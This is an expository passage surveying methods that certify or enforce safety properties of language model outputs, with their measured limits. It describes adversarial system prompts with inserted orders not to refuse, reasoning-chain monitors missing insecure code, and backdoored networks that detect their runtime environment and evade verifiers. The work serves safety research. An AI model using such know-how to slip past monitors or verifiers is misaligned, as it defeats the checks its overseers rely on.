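Anyone can download an open-weight model and give it any system prompt, so a result for one prompt is of limited use. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore certified the share of risky prompts in a whole collection. They wrote personas that make a request seem legitimate, such as a tool for repairing damaged databases. A program then inserted sentences at random, such as an order not to refuse. This gave about 4,000 to 10,000 combinations of request and system prompt for each task, from which they drew the 300.

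Only the choice of prompts is random here, because BEAVER evaluates each prompt without sampling. A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the number of risky prompts therefore bounds the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky. The intervals overlap, so they don't show that any model leaks less than the others. For code, the lower limit was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama. For toxicity, it ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma.

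For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval's upper end of 23% limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. Another 104 of the 300 prompts were open, and any of them might be risky too. The collections are also narrower than the term "adversarial contexts" suggests. All the privacy prompts use the same persona with different sentences inserted, so the 42% measures the models' response to one script.

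### Reasoning that looks safe

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes read it to judge whether the answer will be safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this practice on two reasoning models. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each chain.

On code, they looked at chains whose draft passed the security oracle. The answer was still certified risky after 11 of 49 such chains (22%) for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and after 80 of 164 (49%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer then added it, so these figures do not show that the models planned one thing and did another. A monitor that reads only the chain would still miss the problem. The test used only ten prompts, so the percentages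 could be very different on another set.

On toxicity, BEAVER rarely certified an answer as risky when the chain before it reached a decision to refuse. It did so after 5.8% of these chains for the first model and 3.0% for the second. But it could seldom prove the answer safe either, and for the Qwen model it did so after only 1 of 301 such chains. A model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the harmless probability stays unresolved.

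### Lower bounds on rare output

Adding up probabilities in a tree of replies can also prove that a model sometimes does something rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for harmful replies. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt and average the model's internal activity over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that tends to go with harmful text. Their program then extends the partial replies that combine a high probability with internal activity close to that direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds.

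The bound is true even if the direction is a poor guide, because the program uses the direction only to decide where to look, and the probabilities it adds up come from the model. With a bad direction, the program finds fewer harmful replies, so the bound is lower than it could be.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of about a thousand tokens, random sampling found no harmful reply, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of one. The guided search proved a lower bound of up to $6\times10^{-7}$, depending on the temperature. At the highest of these bounds, if a million people a day sent that prompt, the model would name one of the chemicals at least once every two days on average.

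The result for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was less informative. The best bound on a similar prompt was about $3\times10^{-14}$, which at a billion requests a day guarantees an average of at least one harmful reply every 90 years or so. Since a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, a bound this small hardly distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. But it comes with examples of harmful replies, which developers can use in further training.

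The method can prove a prompt risky but never safe, because it sets no limit on the harmful replies it hasn't found. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, using as many forward passes as BEAVER had used. On the code task, it proved 12 prompts risky for one model and 13 for the other, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER. On the toxicity task, it proved 6 and 20 risky, compared with 8 and 47. The comparison suits BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky only if the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for far rarer violations.

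### Copied text

The approach gives its clearest results when the forbidden text is known in advance. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reproduce their training data. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book or article and estimated the probability that it would continue with the next 50, allowing up to five tokens to be inserted, deleted or replaced.

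Computing the probability of an exact copy takes a single forward pass. Near copies have too many variants to check one by one, so the team's program keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and, at the end, adds up the probabilities of the near copies among their continuations. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. A reliable estimate from sampling would take about 100,000 samples at a probability of one in a thousand, the lowest the team counts as extraction.

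For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters produces an exact copy 14% of the time and a near copy at least 72% of the time. With Llama 2 70B, looking for near copies revealed 1,606 passages of the novel that a test for exact copies would have missed. For 1,289 of these, the model had no chance of producing an exact copy because the tests drew each token from only the 40 most probable. Often the only difference was something like a space after a dash.

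These replies are longer than BEAVER's, but the search still works because memorised text is so predictable. If a 50-token text has a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens have an average probability of at least about 0.87. Such a text stays close to the model's first choice at almost every step, so a narrow search is likely to find it. A narrow search is less suited to refusals, which can be worded in many ways. The program can also miss near copies, and its upper bound is often loose, so like the search by Nazeri and colleagues, it can prove that a problem exists but not that it is absent.

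### Rules about the order of events

All of these methods evaluate a reply as a whole. Engineers who verify other random systems, such as network protocols, often use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can also express when something happens. The formula $P_{\ge 0.9}(G\,\varphi)$ means that, with probability at least 0.9, condition $\varphi$ holds at every step. Replacing $G$ with $F$ changes "at every step" to "at some step".

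*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) to generated text. Its tool, LLMChecker, treats every partial text as a state and gives it a number, such as a readability score or a count of male and female words. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A standard model checker then computes the probability that a given formula holds.

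The tests covered texts of only 2 to 10 tokens. LLMChecker built about 255,000 states and took roughly 13 hours to find how often Mistral-7B continues "The player won because" with text that leans male within five tokens. The answer was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for text that leans female, so the team concluded that the model has a male bias.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. LLMChecker's results are exact for the shortened tree, but the dead ends can hold a large share of the probability. In this test, each step had to keep at least 80% of the probability. If each kept exactly 80%, 33% would be left after five tokens, and the true figure for male text could be from 3.65% to about 71%. With ten tokens and a share of 60%, as in the readability tests, as little as 0.6% might be left. A low probability that a text stays readable may then mean only that most texts fell outside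 the shortened tree. Reporting the dead-end probability alongside each result, as BEAVER does with its upper bound, would show how much remains unknown.

### Short replies and fixed settings

Length is the main obstacle for BEAVER too. Even if every token of a reply has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole reply falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 31 tokens. With longer replies, BEAVER has more texts above the tolerance to expand, and more probability remains in texts below it. For one model and task, dividing the tolerance by ten required five to seven times as many forward passes.

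With a limit of 32 tokens, a verdict that a prompt is risky also holds for longer replies if later tokens cannot undo a violation. A safe verdict may not hold, because a model can write a polite opening sentence and become abusive in the next paragraph. Most chatbot replies are much longer than 32 tokens, so BEAVER gives stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

BEAVER also needs the model's full next-token probabilities. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, and developers can get them for their own models, but outsiders can't use BEAVER on a model they reach only through a company's service.

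Each result holds for one way of drawing tokens. The main tests used the raw distribution. Lowering the temperature and excluding improbable tokens makes the model more predictable and easier to verify. For Qwen3-4B on code, a typical configuration of this kind cut the open prompts from 144 to 9 and the forward passes from about 1,130 to 305. Nearly all of the newly settled prompts were safe, and the number of risky prompts hardly changed, from 103 to 102. On toxicity, the number of risky prompts fell from 52 to 45, and to 31 when the model always chose its most probable token. A company should therefore verify the settings it uses, and repeat the work if it changes them.

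### When the oracle is wrong

The bounds are guaranteed only for the property the oracle checks, which may differ from the one people care about. In the privacy task, a reply counts as a leak if it contains any address on the list, whoever owns it, even if the model merely copied that address from the five examples in the prompt. Some addresses are so close to their owner's name that a model could guess them without having memorised them. In a test by Nazeri and colleagues, the words treated as harmful included the name of a common programming package for working with network traffic, and one reply counted as harmful began by warning the user that breaking into someone's Wi-Fi is illegal.

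Suppose the oracle passes some bad replies, with total probability $a$, and rejects some good ones, with total probability $b$. The true probability of a good reply then lies in

$$[\,P_{LB}-a+b,\;\;P_{UB}-a+b\,].$$

In the small tree at the start, the interval was [0.6, 0.7]. If the oracle misses insults that make up 5% of the model's replies, and makes no other mistakes, the true interval is [0.55, 0.65]. More computation narrows the interval but doesn't correct this shift.

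Wadhwa and colleagues varied Detoxify's threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 in an earlier version of the toxicity test, and the number of risky prompts changed by at most 42 out of 318. This suggests that the results do not depend much on the exact threshold, but an insult that Detoxify fails to recognise may score below every threshold in that range.

Wadhwa and colleagues answer the wider objection that developers already depend on these oracles to score benchmarks and red-team their models, so a bad oracle would undermine those results too. This is a fair answer to anyone who would otherwise run the same classifier on a sample of outputs, since BEAVER adds no new mistakes. It is less convincing when people do the red-teaming, because they read the outputs and can notice when a classifier has misjudged one. Developers could combine BEAVER with human review by having people label a random sample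 of the model's outputs to estimate $a$ and $b$. The interval for real toxicity would then depend on a sample again, and would hold only with some stated confidence.

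## Guarantees enforced while the model writes

BEAVER can prove that a model breaks a rule too often, but it doesn't prevent the model from breaking it. Whoever runs the model can add software that blocks or repairs bad output, as the conformal method does by deleting doubtful claims. Some of this software comes with a guarantee that holds for every prompt and for models of any size. The guarantee follows from how the software works, so nobody has to analyse the weights, but it holds only while the software is in place.

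### Masking invalid tokens

Developers use this approach mostly to control format. If another program has to read the model's reply, a single missing bracket can make it useless. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this by removing, at each step, every token that would make a valid reply impossible. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that takes the unfinished text and the grammar and returns the tokens that may come next.

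Suppose the reply must be a JSON object with a whole number in a field called "refund", and the model has just written the field's name and a colon. The parser's state records that one brace is open and that a number must follow. The model gives "about" a probability of 0.5, "40" a probability of 0.3 and "35" a probability of 0.2. The mask sets "about" to zero. The software then renormalises, which means dividing the other two by their total of 0.5, so "40" gets 0.6 and "35" gets 0.4. It draws one of them and updates the parser's state, and a closing brace becomes permissible. If $w$ is the text so far and $V(w)$ the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token $t$ is

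$$P_{\text{mask}}(t\mid w)=\frac{P(t\mid w)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{t'\in V(w)}P(t'\mid w).$$

At every step, the mask leaves at least one way to complete the reply correctly, so any reply the model finishes is valid. No prompt can change this, because the mask depends only on the grammar and the text the model has written so far.

A reply can still be cut off if it reaches the length limit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found that masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Unfinished replies may account for some of those that were still invalid. The guarantee also depends on the masking software. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six widely used tools on about 10,000 format definitions from real applications and found gaps in what they support.

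### How masking changes the odds

Masking guarantees a valid reply, but it can change which valid reply is most likely. Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model's only tokens are "yes", "no", "if" and an end token. Without masking, the model starts 50% of its replies with "yes", 40% with "no" and 10% with "if". Of the replies that start with "yes", 90% continue with "if" to add a condition. Of those that start with "no", 80% stop there.

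| Reply | Model's own probability | Share of the model's valid replies | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 13.5% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 55.6% |
| no | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 86.5% | 0.4 / 0.9 = 44.4% |

Without masking, the model is more than six times as likely to write a plain "no" as a plain "yes", but with masking, "yes" is more likely. At the first step, the mask checks only whether "yes" can lead to a valid reply, not how rarely the model would stop there. The mask then removes "if" as the next word, which turns a conditional yes into an unconditional one.

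Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect on Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1, and only 30% of the replies ended in 1. The model often started with 0, and the grammar then forced it to write four more zeros.

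To get the right proportions, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely, would then complete a valid reply. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 for "yes" and 0.4 × 0.8 for "no". For a real grammar, nobody can calculate these chances exactly. The software could instead let the model write freely and discard invalid replies until a valid one appears, but this takes far too long if valid replies are rare.

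Park and colleagues' program, ASAp, estimates the chances from its own earlier samples. When it finds that a beginning mostly leads to invalid text, it gives that beginning less weight. The estimates provably converge to the right values, though often slowly. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, ordinary masking did better, with 363 correct samples against 69, because its bias happened to favour the most likely answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls ASAp impractical because it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes repeatedly editing complete replies instead. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), the editing method can converge quickly on structured tasks. A third method, which keeps a population of partial replies, suits graphics processors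 but needs more memory.

### Valid format and correct answers

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes models reason worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the grammar allows the correct answer. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid reply, because it divides that probability by numbers no greater than 1. In the example, "yes" rose from 0.05 to 0.56 and "no" from 0.32 to 0.44, so the correct answer became more likely whichever it was.

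This proof is consistent with the distortion Park and colleagues found, because Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, and by that standard masking can only help. In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of four names, and a second model extracted the answer. Requiring that answer to be exactly four letters raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for all six models.

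Lee and colleagues instead gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format. Averaged over their open-weight models and three reasoning tests, accuracy was 61.5% with no format request, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three of the four commercial models lost almost nothing when only asked for a format.

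Some losses are much larger than the averages. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing an XML format lowered GPT-5.4-nano's score on competition mathematics by 59 points. The model often skipped the calculation and filled in the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which still satisfies the format guarantee.

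A format that doesn't allow reasoning causes a more basic problem. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a model restricted to a finite list of answers can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. For a yes-or-no answer, the model must do all its computation in a single forward pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can always determine whether a route connects two points in a network, however well it is trained. If the grammar also allows intermediate steps, a suitable model can carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps.

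The paper's program, also called CRANE, therefore lets the model reason freely. It turns the mask on only when the model writes an opening marker, such as two angle brackets, and turns it off at a closing marker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage in a valid format. The mathematics task asks for a formula, and the logic task asks for a translation of English sentences into logic.

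| Task and model | Masked throughout | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 / 99 | 29 / 82 | 38 / 94 |
| Mathematics, QwQ-32B | 38 / 91 | 43 / 87 | 46 / 88 |
| Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 / 86 | 32 / 57 | 46 / 86 |

On mathematics, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning for all nine models. But its guarantee is narrower, because it covers only the text between the markers and applies only if the model writes the opening marker.

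Other results also favour reasoning first and formatting later. When *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) forced GPT-4o-mini to answer hard mathematics questions through a function call, the model left out its visible reasoning and got 10% right. Adding the format after the reasoning recovered 87% of the accuracy this model had lost to formatting. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat their own answers, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. This method requires two calls to the model instead of one.

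### Limiting a chatbot to its subject

No grammar can describe "health advice", so keeping a chatbot on topic requires another kind of filter, such as the guide model of Emde and colleagues. When the general model answers the prompt $x$ with a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens, their algorithm, VALID, accepts the reply only if

$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $L(y\mid x)$ is the general model's probability for the reply, $G(y)$ is the guide's, and $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, VALID tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. The limit grows with $N$ because even on permitted subjects the general model usually gives each token a higher probability than the guide does, and these differences multiply.

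The guarantee follows in two steps. In a single attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the general model writes it, which has probability $L(y\mid x)$, and only if that probability is within the limit. An attack that pushes the probability above the limit makes the system reject the reply. With up to $T$ attempts, the complete system $M$ therefore satisfies, for every prompt $x$,

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\cdot2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

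The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, because the prompt isn't an input to the guide. For example, suppose $k=3$, with one attempt and a reply of 20 tokens. If the reply is about tax fraud and a medical guide gives its tokens a typical probability of 0.01, the bound is $(8\times0.01)^{20}$, or about $10^{-22}$. If the reply is about asthma and the typical probability is 0.2, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

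Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. For the medical system, they combined Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. They set $k$ so that each system rejected 10% of permitted replies. In all three systems, 95% of the off-topic test replies then had a bound below $10^{-10}$.

Guaranteeing a bound for all the off-topic test replies at once loses more correct answers, because the guarantee is only as strong as the loosest bound on any reply. The team measured this loss on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, where Llama alone scored 73.4%. With VALID added, they counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score was 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic test reply, and 47.7% with $10^{-10}$. In their example, a service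 that tolerates one off-topic reply a year needs a bound of about $10^{-9}$, so it would probably lose a large share of the correct answers too.

The guide doesn't see the prompt, which protects it from attacks but also causes errors. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns and a bad one to "How often should I shower?", but the guide gives it the same probability in both cases. Small guides also have trouble telling a sentence from its opposite, so while VALID can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, it may well let the chatbot give the wrong dose.

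### Checking answers against a written policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which translates a company's policy and a chatbot's answer into logic and uses an SMT solver to determine whether the answer follows from the policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) presented the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The design and results described here come from a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues.

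In the preparation stage, language models turn the policy document into a list of variables and rules. A rule might state that the fee in the low season is 0.75 times the regular fee. Experts at the company can then inspect the rules, test them on examples and correct them. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. If $M$ is the set of policy rules, ARc calls the answer valid when

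$$M\wedge P\models C,$$

which means that $C$ is true in every situation that satisfies both the rules and the premises. By default, all three translations must agree, and the solver checks this too.

In one example, a 40% discount for seniors brings the low-season price of a park to \$35.75, including a processing fee and tax. A senior with \$35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of credit. Using credits lowers the senior discount to 25%, yet with \$15 of credits the total comes to about \$35.34. The solver found this combination and reported that the answer does not follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both classified the answer as valid.

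For the main test, An and colleagues took questions about policy documents and altered some of the correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They ran 563 cases three times each, using policy rules that no person had checked. The table compares ARc with language models used as judges and with LINC, an earlier logic-based system.

| Checker | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Good answers approved (of 1,131) | Bad answers among those approved (%) |
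|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6 |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8 |
| Three votes from a language-model judge agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6 |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 7.3 |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 1.3 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness for ARc because it wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers. This is a measured rate, not soundness in the logical sense, though abstaining helps a system meet either standard, as they acknowledge. They chose this measure because a company mainly wants to know how often requests lead to wrong approvals.

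The last column matters more to a customer who receives an approved answer, and there ARc's advantage over a language-model judge is small. With only ten wrong approvals, the difference could be chance. ARc also approved just 15% of the good answers, while the judge with extended reasoning approved 55%. Most of ARc's high soundness score therefore comes from approving very little. LINC approved even less, and failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

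A company can send an unapproved answer to a person or have the chatbot revise it using the solver's counterexamples. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Revising an answer until a checker accepts it may exploit the checker's mistakes, but ARc was fairly resistant to this. Of 14 questions that the documents could not answer, ARc approved a revised answer to one, while the other checkers approved revised answers to between 9 and 14. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

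### The unproved translation

The solver's deduction is reliable, but it starts from logic that language models wrote, and no theorem shows that this logic matches the original sentences. Comparing three translations instead of using one cut the number of bad answers ARc approved from 27 to 10. Three models can still misread a sentence in the same way and agree on the wrong formula.

Translating the policy is difficult too. An and colleagues examined Ryanair's refund rules, under which passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. The rules later list exceptions, such as for people who were denied boarding, but the automatic translation treated the general rule as absolute. Some sentences were unclear even to people. For example, one allows refunds after a delay of at least five hours but does not specify whether this includes passengers who travelled anyway.

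After people spent several hours making corrections, ARc approved 20 of 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of 18 bad ones, down from 2. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of wrong approvals would be 15%. About two thirds of the test cases had also been available during the corrections.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check a language model's translation of a legal rule into logic by having the model translate the logic back into English and then into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to find and repair the step that caused the error. Equivalence is evidence that the translation is faithful, but the check misses an error in the first formula if the later translations preserve it. Even when a translation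 passes, Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using it in a safety-critical system unless an independent expert reviews it.

The same difficulty arises when the rules govern actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an AI agent's written instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for access rules. A separate program enforces these rules whenever the agent tries to use a tool. A parser can prove that the rules are well formed and don't contradict each other, but a language model judges whether they match the instructions.

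### A verified system and a verified model

All of these methods restrict the complete system without changing the model's weights. Emde and colleagues know of no certificate for the general model alone except the trivial one that no reply has a probability above 1. A company that hosts its own model can keep the filter between the model and the public, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

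Unlike a proof about weights, a guarantee enforced from outside can also survive a change of model. The bound for VALID holds whatever general model proposes the replies, as long as the software reads that model's probabilities correctly. A company could retrain or replace the model and keep the same bound, although VALID might reject a different share of good replies. Grammar masks carry over in the same way. ARc's error rates have to be measured again if a company changes the language models or the documents, because they were measured on particular models translating particular documents.

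## Whether the guarantee holds for the system that runs

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds almost every result, runs on whatever hardware is available, and often uses a compressed copy of the weights. A property proved for the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the program. More basically, customers of an online service cannot see which model the provider runs.

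### Rounding can break a certificate

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to break certificates that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had produced for small image classifiers. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it. They then took the point in the certified region closest to changing the label and randomly altered its pixels by tiny amounts, so that a rounding error might change the label. This worked in 82 of 320 cases, which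 covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the same network. A fast convolution method with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Certificates from random sampling have a similar weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes models that the standard procedure certifies at chosen points even though misclassified inputs lie close by. It also gives a corrected procedure, which adds almost no overhead for images.

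How much rounding matters depends largely on who supplies the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. With ordinarily trained image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, so the certificates stayed the same, but it magnified the rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a misclassified image within the certified distance. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the number was 370, or 7.9% of the certified images.

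### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another. One network contains a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$, and then subtracts $2^{53}$, which gives 512 in that order. If a program starts with $2^{53}$ instead, rounding removes each added 1 and the result is 0, which switches on a hidden part of the network that changes its answers. A version that is easier to trigger classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, and 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

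The team ran eight verifiers on these networks. All of them detected the easiest backdoor, but none detected the backdoor with 512 ones or another that responds to a switch between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. That last backdoor worked, cutting accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The network with 512 ones never misbehaved in the environments the team tried, so missing it may seem excusable.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds remain sound if they follow the deployed program's exact order of additions, precision and rounding. Few verifiers do this. Casadio and colleagues compared four verifiers on medical questions. According to Murray, three of them (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA) assume exact arithmetic, and the fourth, ERAN, allows for rounding. ERAN's two methods, DeepPoly and DeepZ, were still among those that failed the backdoor tests, because allowing for rounding under one order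 and precision does not necessarily cover another.

Murray's own certifier bounds the rounding error over the whole region and requires the margin to exceed it. With 32-bit numbers, the share of certified images fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on handwritten digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% on colour photographs. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised the 18.9% to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, neither this certifier nor ERAN certified any images. This is discouraging because language models commonly run at 16 bits. However, graphics processors often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, and Murray expects that modelling this would help.

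Another option is to verify the program's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 but got 121 wrong.

### Certificates after quantisation

Providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. A network verified in floating point can become vulnerable after quantisation, so *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train and certify the quantised network directly.

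An old certificate may still hold if the change to the model is small enough. Suppose a proof shows that the right label leads by at least 0.5 throughout a region. If quantisation changes each score by at most 0.2, the lead is still at least 0.1. If it can change each score by 0.3, the old proof no longer shows that the right label leads. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a way to compute bounds on these changes.

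Networks that use only whole numbers are easier to verify in one respect, because a sum comes out the same in any order unless it overflows. But *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that a general form of the verification problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

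At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so a model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

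The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. It might give a sum of 1,000 terms to one processor core when the batch is large, but divide it among four cores when the batch is small. The rounding then differs slightly, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens and therefore the text that follows. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in a random order. The team found this largely irrelevant, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits.

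In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. They tested four models in twelve set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its reply to the same question varied by about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both measures of variation fell to zero. The competition test has only 30 questions, which exaggerates the variation in accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

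The effect also occurs at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the token probabilities themselves shift, which is why two runs of BEAVER gave different results for a few prompts.

Developers can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. *BlockLock* (2026) measured a slowdown of more than a factor of two for such routines in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Its own method, which keeps the shape of the batch fixed, had a slowdown of only 5.4% to 6.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for its routines. The slowdown is therefore becoming a weak reason to accept random variation. A different type of processor or a new software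 version may still change the answers.

### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show a customer that the advertised model wrote a reply, without revealing the weights. The layer-by-layer design in *NanoZK* (2026) shows the main steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string computed from them. Finding different weights that match it is infeasible in practice.
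2. The provider runs the model and commits to the output of every layer.
3. For each layer, the provider proves that the output follows from the input and the committed weights.
4. The customer's software checks each proof, checks that each layer starts from the previous layer's output, and compares the weight commitment with the advertised model's.

Checking can take far less work than running the model. Suppose the provider reports that matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

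$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

This test needs only matrix-vector products, and a wrong $C$ almost never passes if the entries of $r$ come from a large enough set. Many proof systems for language models use sumcheck, a more elaborate relative of this test that lets the checker work from commitments instead of the matrices. For steps such as softmax, the provider can prove that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

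zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system of this kind for large models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares it with FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic, and with Solberg's own system, Sable. Each figure is for a single graphics processor, though of different types.

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes |
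| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | No |

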